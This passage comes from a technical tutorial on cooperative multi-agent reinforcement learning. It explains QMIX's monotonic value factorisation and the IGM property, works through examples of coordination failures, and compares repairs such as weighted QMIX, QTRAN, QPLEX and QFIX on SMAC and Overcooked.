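What VDN needs from the sum is only that the agents' separate choices agree with the best joint choice. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named this property individual-global-max (IGM). Utilities satisfy it for a team value at a joint history $\mathbf h$ if

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf a} Q_{tot}(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)=\Big(\arg\max_{a_1}Q_1(h_1,a_1),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{a_n}Q_n(h_n,a_n)\Big).$$

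The definition of IGM needs to handle ties carefully. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team loses 1 if the choices differ. If each agent is indifferent between its two actions, both are individually best, but two of the four combinations incur the loss. Baisero, Bhati and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore define IGM with sets, requiring the set of combinations of individually best actions to equal the set of best joint actions.

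IGM concerns the team value that the algorithm has learned, which may be wrong. If that value is highest for a bad joint action, the agents will choose that action. Baisero and colleagues stress that IGM guarantees neither an optimal policy nor convergence. It reduces the computation needed to find the joint action with the highest learned value, and it lets each agent act alone.

### Why monotonicity is enough

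Rashid and colleagues designed QMIX around the fact that many functions besides the sum have this property. QMIX sets $Q_{tot}=f(Q_1,\dots,Q_n)$ and requires

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial Q_i}\ge 0\quad\text{for every agent } i,$$

so raising any agent's utility never lowers the team value.

The proof takes any joint action and improves it one agent at a time. Let $a_i^*$ be an action that maximises agent $i$'s utility, and leave out the histories, which stay fixed. Replacing $a_1$ by $a_1^*$ raises the first argument of $f$ or leaves it alone, and does not touch the others, so $f$ cannot fall. The same holds for agent 2 and so on:

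$$f\big(Q_1(a_1),Q_2(a_2),\dots,Q_n(a_n)\big)\le f\big(Q_1(a_1^*),Q_2(a_2),\dots,Q_n(a_n)\big)\le\dots\le f\big(Q_1(a_1^*),\dots,Q_n(a_n^*)\big).$$

The starting point was arbitrary, so no joint action has a higher team value than $(a_1^*,\dots,a_n^*)$.

The proof allows derivatives of zero, in which case the set version of IGM can fail. If $f$ does not depend on agent 2's utility in some situation, all of agent 2's actions give the same team value, even though their utilities differ. This failure is harmless because the agents still choose one of the best joint actions. Strictly positive derivatives rule out these extra ties.

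Monotonicity is sufficient for IGM but, as Son and colleagues point out, not necessary. It excludes, for example, team values under which an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same step.

### The networks

QMIX uses three kinds of neural network. A utility network computes each agent's utilities, the mixer combines the utilities of the chosen actions into the team value, and hypernetworks compute the mixer's weights. A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. Rashid and colleagues used the settings below on SMAC.

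The utility network contains a gated recurrent unit, a common type of recurrent layer, with a memory vector of 64 numbers. At each step, the network takes the agent's observation and previous action and outputs one utility per action. The previous action is part of the agent's history, and the network could not reliably infer it, because agents sometimes act at random during training. All agents share one utility network, so the input also includes an agent identifier.

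The mixer has one hidden layer of 32 units. With $\mathbf q$ as the list of the agents' utilities for their chosen actions, it computes

$$Q_{tot}=\mathbf w_2(s)^{\top}\,\mathrm{ELU}\big(W_1(s)\,\mathbf q+\mathbf b_1(s)\big)+b_2(s),$$

where $\mathrm{ELU}(z)$ equals $z$ for positive $z$ and $e^z-1$ otherwise. All entries of $W_1$ and $\mathbf w_2$ are non-negative. The derivative of $Q_{tot}$ with respect to a utility is a sum of products of these weights and slopes of the ELU, none of which is negative, so the mixer is monotonic whatever the weights happen to be.

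The mixing network uses the ELU activation, which always has a positive slope and so passes gradients back even from negative inputs. The more common ReLU would be risky here because it passes back no gradient from a negative input, and non-negative weights tend to keep negative utilities negative. If all the hidden units went negative, every agent would stop learning at once.

The weights and biases depend on the true state $s$. For a team of five, the hypernetworks turn each state into 225 numbers: 160 first-layer weights, 32 second-layer weights, and 33 biases. The hypernetworks take the absolute value of the weights but not of the biases.

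QMIX feeds the state into hypernetworks, which produce the mixer's weights. The hypernetworks' own weights can have any sign, so the team value can depend on the state in any way. If the state went straight into the mixer with the utilities, the non-negative weights would apply to it too. The team value could then never fall as an enemy's health rises, or be highest at a medium distance from the enemy. Using hypernetworks also lets the state change how much each agent's utility counts, for instance when one unit is fighting and another is far from the battle.

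The biases can be negative because they do not multiply any utility. The final bias $b_2(s)$ shifts the value of every joint action in a state by the same amount, without changing their ranking. For example, it can represent that a battle is going badly whatever the agents do next. The first-layer biases determine where each hidden unit switches from curved to linear, which changes how strongly a utility affects the team value but never the direction of the effect.

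### What the state cannot do

The agents never receive the state, which limits what QMIX can represent in a Dec-POMDP even when a monotonic function of suitable utilities would be adequate under full observation. In the tiger problem, suppose the tiger is behind the right door, but an agent has heard a misleading noise on the left and so assigns a higher utility to opening the right door. If the teammate listens, the team's reward is 9 for opening the left door and -101 for opening the right. The mixer receives the simulator's state, which includes the tiger's position, but it cannot reverse the agent's ranking because that would require a negative weight. At most, it can reduce the difference in value between the two doors to zero.

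As Rashid and colleagues acknowledge, QMIX's team value can therefore be wrong in particular states. An agent that cannot distinguish these states must rank its actions the same way in all of them anyway. *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marchesini, Baisero et al., 2024) proves that the state introduces no additional bias into QMIX.

### Collecting data and training

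QMIX stores whole episodes in a replay buffer and samples from them repeatedly, whereas MAPPO discards each batch after a few epochs. On SMAC, Rashid and colleagues kept the most recent 5,000 episodes. Training repeats the following cycle.

1. The agents play one episode. At each step, each agent independently takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise the action with its highest utility. This rule, known as epsilon-greedy exploration, starts with $\varepsilon=1$ and lowers it to 0.05 over the first 50,000 steps.
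2. The program adds the episode to the buffer, including states, observations, actions and rewards.
3. It draws 32 episodes at random and runs the utility network through each of them from the first step, which rebuilds the memory vectors.
4. The mixer combines the utilities of the recorded actions into a team value for every step, and the program computes a target for each of these values.
5. One gradient step changes the utility network and the hypernetworks together so as to reduce the squared differences between values and targets.

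For a single step, with primes marking the next step, the loss and the target are

$$L=\big(y-Q_{tot}(\mathbf h,\mathbf a,s)\big)^2,\qquad y=r+\gamma\,Q^-_{tot}(\mathbf h',\mathbf a^*,s').$$

If the episode ends at this step, $y$ equals $r$. The superscript minus marks the target network, an older copy of all the networks that the program refreshes every 200 episodes. Without it, each update would also change its own target. The joint action $\mathbf a^*$ consists of each agent's individually best action at the next step. Monotonicity guarantees that this is the best joint action, so the program doesn't need to search over combinations.

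The SMAC experiments also used double Q-learning, in which the current utility network selects $\mathbf a^*$ and the target network evaluates it. A maximum over noisy estimates tends to be too high, because it favours actions whose value the network happens to overestimate. Using different networks to select and evaluate the actions reduces this error.

The buffer holds the latest 5,000 episodes, and QMIX draws 32 of them for an update after each new episode, so an episode is used in about 32 updates on average. Old episodes remain usable because the target takes its next action from the current utilities, not from the policy that collected the data. They also remain usable because the team value takes every agent's action as input, which avoids the non-stationarity that makes stored experience unreliable for independent Q-learning.

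Exploration is noisy when many agents explore at once. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, no agent explores in 77 per cent of steps in a team of five, but this falls to 25 per cent in a team of 27.

Training on complete episodes also lets gradients flow from the end of a battle back to its beginning, while in MAPPO they stop at the edge of a ten-step chunk. This difference is an implementation choice. Amato notes in a 2024 tutorial that recurrent Q-learning is commonly implemented with training on short sequences of fixed length, such as ten steps.

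### A worked update

Suppose two agents can each fire or retreat, and the mixer has two hidden units. At the current step, agent 1's utilities are 1.0 for firing and 0.4 for retreating, and it fires. Agent 2's utilities are 0.5 for firing and −0.2 for retreating, but it retreats because it is exploring. The team receives a reward of 1.

At the next step, the current network gives agent 1 utilities of 0.9 for firing and 0.6 for retreating, and agent 2 utilities of 0.1 and 0.8. So the best joint action is for agent 1 to fire and agent 2 to retreat. The target network gives these two actions utilities of 0.8 and 1.0. The mixers then compute the following.

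| | Current step, current network | Next step, target network |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities | 1.0 and −0.2 | 0.8 and 1.0 |
| First hidden unit | 0.5 × 1.0 + 1.0 × (−0.2) + 0.1 = 0.4 | 1.0 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.5 |
| Second hidden unit | 1.0 × 1.0 + 0.5 × (−0.2) − 1.0 = −0.1 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 1.0 × 1.0 − 0.4 = 1.0 |
| After the ELU | 0.4 and −0.095 | 1.5 and 1.0 |
| Team value | 2 × 0.4 + 1 × (−0.095) + 0.5 = 1.205 | 1 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 = 2.3 |

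The weights differ between the columns because the hypernetworks receive a different state and, in the target network, have older parameters. With $\gamma=0.99$, the target is $1+0.99\times 2.3=3.277$. The team value was 2.072 below this target, so the squared error is 4.29.

The update now raises the utilities of both recorded actions. In this state, a small increase in agent 1's utility for firing raises the team value by 1.90 times that amount, and the same increase in agent 2's utility for retreating raises it by 2.45 times that amount, so the update raises agent 2's utility more. In VDN, both factors would be 1.

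This single sample doesn't show that the retreat helped. If the reward was due entirely to agent 1, only other episodes in which agent 2 acts differently in similar situations can correct the error of crediting its retreat. Before the update, the mixer's output for the team value would have been higher, at 2.95, if agent 2 had fired instead.

### What a monotonic mixer gains over a sum

Rashid and colleagues illustrate the advantage over VDN with a game of one step, in which two agents each choose A or B.

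| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 1 | 8 |

Switching to B always raises the payoff, by 1 if the other agent plays A and by 7 if it plays B. A sum of per-agent values must give the switch the same value in both cases. If all four joint actions occur equally often, the additive table with the smallest squared error has −1.5 and 2.5 in its first row and 2.5 and 6.5 in its second.

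A monotonic mixer can represent the payoffs exactly, and a single hidden unit is enough. Give both agents a utility of 0 for A and 1 for B, so that the utilities add up to $x$, the number of agents that play B. Set both first-layer weights to $\ln 7$, the first bias to $-2\ln 7$, the second-layer weight to $49/6$ and the final bias to 8. The input to the ELU is then never positive, and the formula simplifies to

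$$Q_{tot}=8+\tfrac{49}{6}\big(7^{\,x-2}-1\big)=\frac{7^x-1}{6},$$

which equals 0, 1 and 8 for $x=0$, 1 and 2.

VDN nevertheless picks the right joint action in this game, because 6.5 is the largest entry in its table. The error matters when the game is part of a longer task, because Q-learning uses the value of the best next action to update the values of earlier steps. Rashid and colleagues added an earlier step at which agent 1 chooses between this game and one that gives a reward of 7 whatever the agents do. After 5,000 episodes of purely random play, VDN estimated the value of the fixed-reward game at 6.94 and the other at 6.35, so it chose the fixed-reward game and received 7. QMIX estimated them at 6.93 and 7.92, which are 7 and 8 discounted by 0.99, and received 8. Both agents observed the full state, so partial observability did not cause VDN's failure.

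QMIX also estimated the highest payoff much more accurately than VDN did on randomly generated payoff tables for two to four agents with two to four actions each.

For some monotonic payoffs, however, the usual mixer is no better than a sum. A single hidden layer of ELUs cannot approximate every monotonic function, although Rashid and colleagues state that any wide enough mixer with non-negative weights can. The ELU's slope never decreases as its input grows, so raising one agent's utility never reduces the effect of another agent's switch to a higher-utility action. If the payoffs are changed to 0, 7, 7 and 8, the first agent's switch to B adds 7 but the second agent's adds only 1. The closest such a mixer can get is VDN's answer of 1.5, 5.5, 5.5 and 9.5. A hidden layer with a tanh function, whose slope first rises and then falls, removes this restriction. Rashid and colleagues tried tanh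 on SMAC and saw at most small gains in learning speed, so the restriction probably does little harm there.

### Which parts of QMIX matter on SMAC

Most of the evidence from experiments by Rashid and colleagues suggests that QMIX beats VDN on SMAC for reasons other than its ability to represent more payoffs. They chose three maps on which QMIX was far ahead of VDN (3s5z, 2c_vs_64zg and MMM2) and tested versions between the two methods.

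| Version | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VDN-S | VDN's sum plus a bias computed from the state | better than VDN, worse than QMIX |
| QMIX-NS | mixing weights do not depend on the state, but the bias does | very poor on 3s5z, better than VDN-S on the other two |
| QMIX-Lin | a single linear layer, with weights computed from the state | equal to QMIX on 3s5z, worse on the other two |
| QMIX-2Lin | two layers without the ELU | close to QMIX, slightly behind on 2c_vs_64zg |

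QMIX-Lin and QMIX-2Lin can represent the same team values, since two stacked linear layers are equivalent to one. The second layer still improved the results, apparently because it makes the weights easier to learn. On a regression task with random data, two layers reduced the error faster than one, and the ELU made little difference. The mixers that QMIX learned on SMAC were also close to linear. On 2c_vs_64zg, Rashid and colleagues found that the mixer was noticeably nonlinear only near the end of a 53-step episode.

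On these maps, most of QMIX's lead over VDN came from weights that depend on the state and from a mixer that trains easily. The ability to represent payoffs such as 0, 1, 1 and 8 contributed little. More parameters alone do not explain the lead, because doubling the size of VDN's recurrent layer or adding another layer after it improved VDN, especially on MMM2, but did not bring it level with QMIX.

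## Coordination failures that occur even with full observation

When QMIX or MAPPO fails on a partially observable task, the cause may be the form of the method rather than missing information, which is the more obvious explanation. QMIX's monotonic mixer cannot represent every payoff, and MAPPO's policy gradient judges an agent's action by its average result over whatever its teammates happen to do. Either limit can make a team miss its best joint action even if every agent sees the whole state. Single-step games show this most clearly because there is nothing in them to observe.

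### When a wrong fit does no harm

Payoffs are non-monotonic if an agent's ranking of its own actions depends on what its teammates do at the same step. In an example from Rashid and colleagues' journal version of QMIX, two agents each choose A or B, and the team earns 2 if both play A, 8 if both play B, and 1 if they differ. Each agent does better by matching its teammate, so its ranking of A and B depends on the teammate's choice. An agent's utility function gives only one ranking of the two actions, so no monotonic mixer can reproduce these payoffs.

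QMIX has to approximate the payoff table. This example assumes that all four joint actions occur equally often in training and that the mixer finds the monotonic table with the smallest squared error. If both agents rank B above A, the value when both choose A cannot exceed the value when one chooses A and the other B. The payoffs 2, 1 and 1 break this rule, so the best fit replaces all three with their average.

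| Joint action | Payoff | Best monotonic fit |
|---|---|---|
| both play A | 2 | 1.33 |
| A and B | 1 | 1.33 |
| B and A | 1 | 1.33 |
| both play B | 8 | 8 |

Three of the four cells are wrong, but both agents still choose B and the team earns 8. In a longer task, these errors would not spread to earlier steps, because Q-learning passes back only the highest value, which is exact here. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) proves that whenever the best monotonic fit ranks the right joint action highest, its value for that action is also correct.

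Non-monotonic payoffs therefore explain a QMIX failure only if the resulting approximation error changes which joint action has the highest estimated value.

### A payoff table that defeats QMIX

In the next example, each agent has four actions, A to D. The team earns 8 if both agents play A, loses 12 if exactly one of them does, and gets 0 otherwise. The table compares two monotonic fits, again with all joint actions equally frequent.

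| | Joint actions | Payoff | Best fit if both rank A last | Best fit if both rank A first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both play A | 1 | 8 | −9.14 | 8 |
| exactly one plays A | 6 | −12 | −9.14 | −4.8 |
| neither plays A | 9 | 0 | 0 | −4.8 |
| total squared error | | | 343 | 518 |

If both agents rank A last, the value of playing A together cannot exceed the value of one agent playing it alone. The best fit gives the seven joint actions that include A their average, $(8-6\times 12)/7=-9.14$, and fits the other nine exactly. If both rank A first, a lone A must be worth at least as much as no A, so the best fit gives the six losses and the nine zeros their average, $-72/15=-4.8$.

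The agents can get the reward of 8 only if both rank A first, and any monotonic fit with that ranking has an error of at least 518. The least-squares fit has a lower error and ranks A last, so the team gets 0. Neither better exploration nor a larger mixer would help, because the calculation already includes every joint action and allows any monotonic function.

Papers usually illustrate this failure with Son and colleagues' three-action version of the game. It is a weaker example than it looks, because an exact least-squares fit would lead both agents to choose A and receive the reward of 8. The best fit that ranks A first has a squared error of 288, against 320 for the best fit that ranks it last. (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues print a different table as QMIX's best fit, with −12 in all five cells that involve A, but its error is 400.) QMIX still failed on this game in practice. After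 20,000 steps of purely random play, Son and colleagues' trained network valued every joint action involving A at −8.08 and the other four at about 0, which almost exactly matches the fit that ranks A last. Gradient descent had settled on the worse of the two solutions, so this was a failure of training rather than representation.

In training, QMIX weights each joint action by how often it appears in the replay buffer rather than uniformly, so its approximation depends on how the agents explore. Son and colleagues observed this in Gaussian Squeeze, a task in which ten agents share a resource and the reward falls if they use too much or too little. With exploration that declined over time, QMIX reached the best policy. With random exploration throughout, it did much worse, although the agents had the same information in both cases.

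However, gradually reducing exploration does not prevent the failure in the four-action game, because once both agents rank A last and each explores in 5 per cent of steps, they play A together only about once in 6,400 steps.

### Policy gradients and relative overgeneralisation

MAPPO has no mixer and no monotonicity constraint, but it meets the same trap. At the start of training, each agent picks its four actions about equally often. Against such a teammate, the expected payoffs are

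$$\text{A: }\ \frac{8-12-12-12}{4}=-7,\qquad \text{any other action: }\ \frac{-12+0+0+0}{4}=-3.$$

The average payoff over all actions is −4, so A has an advantage of −3 and every other action an advantage of +1. The first update therefore makes A less likely for both agents. This lowers A's expected payoff further, so the next update makes A less likely again. An agent gains from playing A only if its teammate plays it with a probability above 3/8, and both agents start at 1/4. With only two actions, they would start at 1/2 and learn to play A.

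A central critic doesn't change this. In a one-step game with nothing hidden, it can learn only the average reward, −4. When both agents play A, each receives an advantage of +12, but an agent that plays A is three times as likely to be alone and receive an advantage of −8. The agents therefore end up never playing A. Neither can then do better by changing only its own policy, so the gradient doesn't lead them back to A.

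In relative overgeneralisation, agents prefer an action that does tolerably well with many teammate actions over one that is excellent with one particular teammate action and bad with any other. It affects both value-based and policy-gradient methods, because both learn about an agent's action from samples in which teammates do many different things.

Longer tasks show the same pattern. Son and colleagues let two or four predators hunt prey on a grid. The team earns 1 if at least two predators catch a prey at the same time, and loses $P$ if one catches it alone. QMIX learned to hunt when $P$ was 0.5, but with four predators and a $P$ of 1 or 1.5, its predators learned to run away from the prey.

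Changing the penalty doesn't change what the predators see, so partial observability alone cannot explain why QMIX succeeds at one penalty and fails at another. It may still contribute, since a predator that cannot see its teammates cannot tell whether a lone catch is likely. In a similar task with eight agents and a penalty of 2, Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues found that QMIX never reached a positive reward. Two actor-critic methods, MADDPG and MASAC, also failed, so methods without a mixer can fail too. QMIX also scores poorly in Google Research Football, where agents see the full state.

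### When agents must choose different actions

A second kind of coordination problem arises when several joint actions are equally good. In the simplest case, two agents each choose one of two actions, and the team earns 1 if they choose differently and 0 otherwise. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) calls this the XOR game and uses it to question both value factorisation and shared policies.

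As in the earlier example of going left or right, two agents that share a policy without identifiers succeed at most half the time. If $n$ agents must choose $n$ different actions, identical policies succeed with probability at most $n!/n^n$, which falls to about 9 per cent for four agents. Unless they break ties at random, greedy agents with identical utilities always choose the same action and earn nothing.

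Identifiers or separate networks remove this limit. Fu and colleagues prove that policy gradients with separate policies can learn an optimal solution of the two-player game. In their SMAC experiments, adding identifiers to a shared PPO policy raised the median win rate from 35.3 to 89.1 per cent on 5m_vs_6m and from 42.3 to 84.4 per cent on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, but made little difference on MMM2. Breaking symmetry may not be the only reason for the gains, because units on a SMAC map always start in the same places, so an identifier also tells an agent where it began.

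Value factorisation has a different difficulty with this game, which is that no team value satisfying IGM can match the payoffs, however flexible the mixer is. If agent 1's utility is higher for the first action, IGM requires agent 1 to play that action in every best joint action, so the solution in which it plays the second cannot also be best. If both agents are indifferent, IGM makes all four joint actions equally good.

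Here too, the agents can still choose correctly despite the misfit, because a best monotonic fit gives one of the two solutions its correct value of 1 and the other three joint actions a value of 1/3. When Fu and colleagues trained VDN, QMIX and QPLEX (a richer mixer described below) with epsilon-greedy exploration, all three learned a value near 1 for one of the solutions. In the main text of their paper, they describe the game as a case where value factorisation fundamentally fails to converge, which is a stronger claim than this result supports.

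The better evidence comes from Bridge, a longer game in which two agents start at opposite ends of a narrow bridge and must swap places. One agent has to wait while the other crosses. Each sees its own position, its goal and the other agent, so nothing relevant is hidden.

| Method | Mean reward over three runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | −1.18 | 0.70 |
| QPLEX | −1.48 | 1.30 |
| Shared policy without identifiers | −0.64 | 0.02 |
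| Shared policy with identifiers | −0.48 | 0.00 |
| Separate policies | −0.48 | 0.00 |
| Best possible | −0.48 | |

The results show that QMIX can fail badly at coordination under full observation, but its mixer may not be the cause. Fu and colleagues describe agent identifiers only for the policy-gradient methods. In Bridge, the observations look the same from both ends, so two greedy agents with the same utilities and no identifiers would make the same move and block each other, whatever mixer was used in training.

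Policy gradient methods can also fail as the number of players grows. In *Learning Progress Driven Multi-Agent Curriculum* (2022), ordinary MAPPO learned no useful strategy for the ten-player game, and success required a curriculum of easier versions. Ten agents acting at random all choose differently only about once in 2,800 attempts, so they hardly ever receive a reward to learn from. A proof that gradients lead to a solution in the two-player game gives little information about how long this takes with ten.

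### Letting agents choose in turn

Independent policies can learn one solution to the different-actions game, but they cannot mix between solutions. If agent 1 tosses a coin, agent 2 does not know the outcome. Fu and colleagues remove this restriction with an autoregressive policy, in which the agents choose in sequence and each one sees the choices already made:

$$\pi(a_1,\dots,a_n\mid \mathbf o)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i,a_1,\dots,a_{i-1}),$$

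where $\mathbf o$ is the list of all agents' observations $o_i$. Agent 1 can now pick either action at random and agent 2 simply takes the other. In a four-player version, where 24 of the 256 joint actions earn a reward, autoregressive policies learned to use all 24. Independent policies always settled on one.

The extra solutions do not earn a higher reward, since one good solution is enough. Fu and colleagues recommend the method mainly for finding varied behaviour. In one StarCraft battle, two marines learned to stand still and fire alternately, so their enemy kept turning from one to the other and never reached either. Fu and colleagues also note that training takes longer, especially with many agents. When they added a simple autoregressive input to HAPPO, another PPO variant for teams, the changes on six football tasks were small compared with the spread between runs.

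Autoregressive policies also violate decentralised execution, because agents must communicate their actions within each time step. A comparison with MAPPO or QMIX therefore measures the effect of the extra information agents have when they act, as well as any improvement in learning.

### Weighting the joint actions that matter

Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues attribute QMIX's failure to least squares weighting every joint action equally. A monotonic team value can select any joint action, including the best one in the four-action game, but not while fitting all the other payoffs well. Their method, weighted QMIX, keeps the monotonic mixer and multiplies the squared errors by weights. In its ideal form, the best joint action has a weight of 1 and every other joint action has a smaller weight $\alpha$.

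In the four-action game with $\alpha=0.1$, the fit that ranks A first has a weighted error of $0.1\times 518=52$. The fit that ranks A last undervalues the best joint action, and because that error gets full weight, its weighted error is 150 even after its values are adjusted to the new weights. The fit that ranks A first now has the lower error, so the agents play A. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues prove that a small enough $\alpha$ has this effect for any payoff table.

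In a large task, the best joint action is unknown, so the practical algorithm trains a second, unrestricted network for the team value alongside QMIX. The algorithm selects the next joint action with the highest QMIX value, evaluates it with the unrestricted network, and trains both networks toward the resulting target. The "optimistic" version gives a sample full weight if its target exceeds QMIX's current value and a weight of $\alpha$ otherwise. The "central" version gives full weight to samples that may involve a better joint action than the current choice.

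In the eight-agent hunting task, both versions of Weighted QMIX succeeded where QMIX failed. On SMAC, they did better than QMIX on several maps when the agents explored for longer, with $\varepsilon$ falling over a million steps instead of 50,000. This fits the explanation, because longer exploration gives QMIX more bad joint actions to fit. But on the corridor map, only plain QMIX with long exploration won any battles. Weighted QMIX improved there when its unrestricted network was given a different architecture, so the original network was part of the problem.

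The proofs assume agents see the full state and the algorithm updates every joint action in every state. Baisero and colleagues point out that the guarantee does not carry over to Dec-POMDPs. Optimistic weights can also mislead when outcomes depend on chance or on something an agent cannot see. An action that sometimes wins and sometimes loses produces targets both above and below its current value, and the rule gives more weight to those above.

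### Making the team value more expressive

Other repairs drop monotonicity and try to cover all team values that satisfy IGM. QTRAN, by Son and colleagues, learns an unrestricted team value $Q$ and, separately, a sum of utilities from which the agents act. Extra loss terms push the two towards the conditions

$$\sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i)-Q(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)+V(\mathbf h)\ \begin{cases}=0 & \text{if every agent plays its own best action,}\\ \ge 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

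where $V$ is a learned offset that does not depend on the actions. If they hold, no joint action can have a higher $Q$ than the agents' own choices. For any joint action, $Q-V$ is at most the sum of the utilities, that sum is at most its value at the individually best actions, and there it equals $Q-V$. In the three-action game, QTRAN learned utilities for A that add up to 8 and chose correctly.

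QTRAN's weakness is that it penalises violations of the conditions but does not rule them out. Its basic version never reached a positive reward with four predators and a penalty of 1.5, although a variant with a stricter condition kept improving. On SMAC, Rashid and colleagues found that QTRAN did poorly on 3s5z and needed far longer than QMIX on the easy map 2s3z. Amato notes in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that the proofs show that QTRAN's solutions satisfy IGM, but not that QTRAN can represent every function that does.

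A class of team values is IGM-complete if it contains every function that satisfies IGM and no others. *QPLEX* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) introduced a mixer designed to have this property. An agent's advantage here is the utility of its action minus its highest utility, so it is zero for the agent's best action and negative for any other. QPLEX multiplies each agent's advantage by a positive weight that may depend on the whole joint action, sums the results, and adds the value of the best joint action. An agent that departs from its best action can then lower the team value by any amount, depending on what the others do, but can never raise it above the value of the best joint action.

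QFIX, by Baisero and colleagues, obtains the same property more simply. It starts from an existing method such as VDN or QMIX and computes

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)=w(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)\,A_{base}(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)+b(\mathbf h),\qquad w>0,$$

where $A_{base}$ is the existing method's team value minus its own maximum, and $w$ and $b$ are small networks. To represent any given function that satisfies IGM, set $b$ to its maximum and $w$ to the ratio between its advantage and $A_{base}$. Both advantages are negative whenever some agent departs from its best action, so the ratio is positive.

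This form can easily represent the four-action game if each agent has a utility of 0 for A and −1 for the other actions, VDN is the base, and $b=8$. If exactly one agent plays A, $A_{base}=-1$, and $w=20$ gives the required −12. If neither does, $A_{base}=-2$, and $w=4$ gives 0.

### How QFIX performs

Baisero and colleagues tested a version that adds a learned correction to the base method's value instead of replacing it. They also blocked gradients through the advantages in the correction, so the correction changes the size of the team's error but leaves each agent's share of the update the same as under the base method. This improved results considerably, though they say nobody fully understands why.

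The SMACv2 experiments covered nine scenarios, combining three StarCraft races with teams of 5, 10 and 20 against equal numbers. They compared VDN, QMIX and QPLEX with three forms of QFIX, one based on VDN, one on QMIX and one similar to QPLEX. Each method had five training runs of 10 million steps per scenario. Averaged over all scenarios, the QFIX versions earned higher returns than VDN and QMIX and marginally higher returns than QPLEX, whose training collapsed in some runs. Only the VDN-based version had a probability significantly above one half of beating each of the other methods when one run of each was chosen at random.

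A larger network does not explain the gain. For Protoss teams of five, the VDN-based version of QFIX has a mixer of about 20,000 parameters, against 38,000 for QMIX and 135,000 for QPLEX. Baisero and colleagues also trained a QMIX with its mixer enlarged to 166,000 parameters, which performed no better in the six scenarios with teams of 5 and 10. A QMIX-based QFIX with its mixer reduced to 29,000 parameters performed no worse in the same scenarios.

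Among the older methods, QPLEX had the highest return, followed by QMIX and then VDN. But QPLEX also had the lowest win rate, while QMIX and VDN had similar win rates. The QFIX versions did well on both measures.

In the SMACv2 experiments, the weights of QPLEX and QFIX depend on the simulator's state rather than the agents' histories, as is common in practice. These versions satisfy IGM but are not IGM-complete under partial observability, so the results show the benefit of a more flexible mixer, not of IGM-completeness.

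The distinction disappears in Overcooked, where each agent sees the whole kitchen. Baisero and colleagues trained every method except QPLEX 20 times for 5 million steps on five kitchen layouts. All of these methods did adequately on the simple Coordination Ring layout. The largest gains were in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the QMIX-based QFIX performed best. Plain QMIX had trouble in several layouts and sometimes did worse than VDN, even though the agents had full information and VDN can represent fewer value functions than QMIX. Baisero and colleagues suggest that simple methods do well in Overcooked because agents can finish many dishes without closely coordinating.

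### What a complete mixer does not guarantee

An IGM-complete mixer removes one possible cause of failure, but neither it nor IGM itself guarantees convergence or an optimal policy. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues found that QPLEX failed on the hunting task, as QMIX did, even though monotonicity does not limit QPLEX.

The order in which things are learned may explain this. A complete mixer can give the 8 in the four-action game its true value only if both agents already rank A first. Under any other ranking, valuing two As above the agents' current choices would violate IGM. Early in training, the average payoff pushes the utilities of A down, as it does for a policy gradient. Training must then reverse the agents' rankings, and gradient descent may fail to do this even though the mixer can represent the final answer. QPLEX can overcome this problem in a small game, however. Wang and colleagues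 report that it finds the best joint action in a harder version of the three-action game, in which two other joint actions earn 6.

Even a mixer that can represent every team value function satisfying Individual-Global-Max (IGM) is limited by decentralised action, because each agent's utilities depend only on its own history. If the best joint action requires agent 1 to act differently depending on what agent 2 has observed, the ideal team value does not satisfy IGM, and the mixer cannot represent it.

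### Why plain QMIX often keeps up

Richer mixers do not regularly beat QMIX on the usual benchmarks, which suggests that monotonicity is not a serious handicap there. QTRAN fell behind QMIX on SMAC, weighted QMIX lost to it on the corridor map, and QPLEX had a lower average win rate on SMACv2. Hu and colleagues found in 2021 that a well-tuned QMIX matches or beats many of its supposed successors on SMAC.

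One likely reason is that most SMAC battles do not strongly penalize miscoordination. The default reward is based on damage, kills and victory and, unlike the hunting task's reward, does not penalize an agent for attacking alone. The mixers that QMIX learned on SMAC were close to linear, which also suggests that an agent's ranking of its actions seldom needs to depend on its teammates' simultaneous choices. Another reason is that QMIX needs a good fit only near the joint actions that the agents take, and the data concentrates there as exploration declines. A richer mixer also adds parameters or losses to train, and this burden can outweigh the benefit of the added flexibility.

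The four-action game and the hunting task show that QMIX can fail because its restriction on team values prevents it from representing a suitable one, but a low score on a SMAC map is not enough to establish that cause. The explanation is convincing when the task penalizes failed coordination, QMIX's performance falls as the penalty rises, and a method without the restriction succeeds on the same observations. The hunting experiments meet all three conditions, but most SMAC comparisons meet none.

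## Training with state information that agents lack when they act

MAPPO and QMIX use the simulator's true state only in training, but the training signal may still be wrong for agents that cannot observe that state. A critic that always receives the state as input may give an agent no credit for gathering information about it.

### A hidden coin

An example with a single agent shows the problem. A coin lies under a cup, heads or tails with equal probability. At each step the agent can look under the cup for a reward of −1, wait for a reward of 0, or guess. A right guess earns 10, a wrong one loses 10, and either ends the episode. The best plan is to look once and then guess, which always earns 9, while guessing without looking earns 0 on average.

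Suppose the agent already guesses correctly once it has looked, but before looking it still picks looking, waiting and guessing equally often. Its expected return $v$ from the start satisfies

$$v=\tfrac13(-1+10)+\tfrac13 v+\tfrac13\cdot 0,$$

so $v=4.5$. After a look, the expected return is 10.

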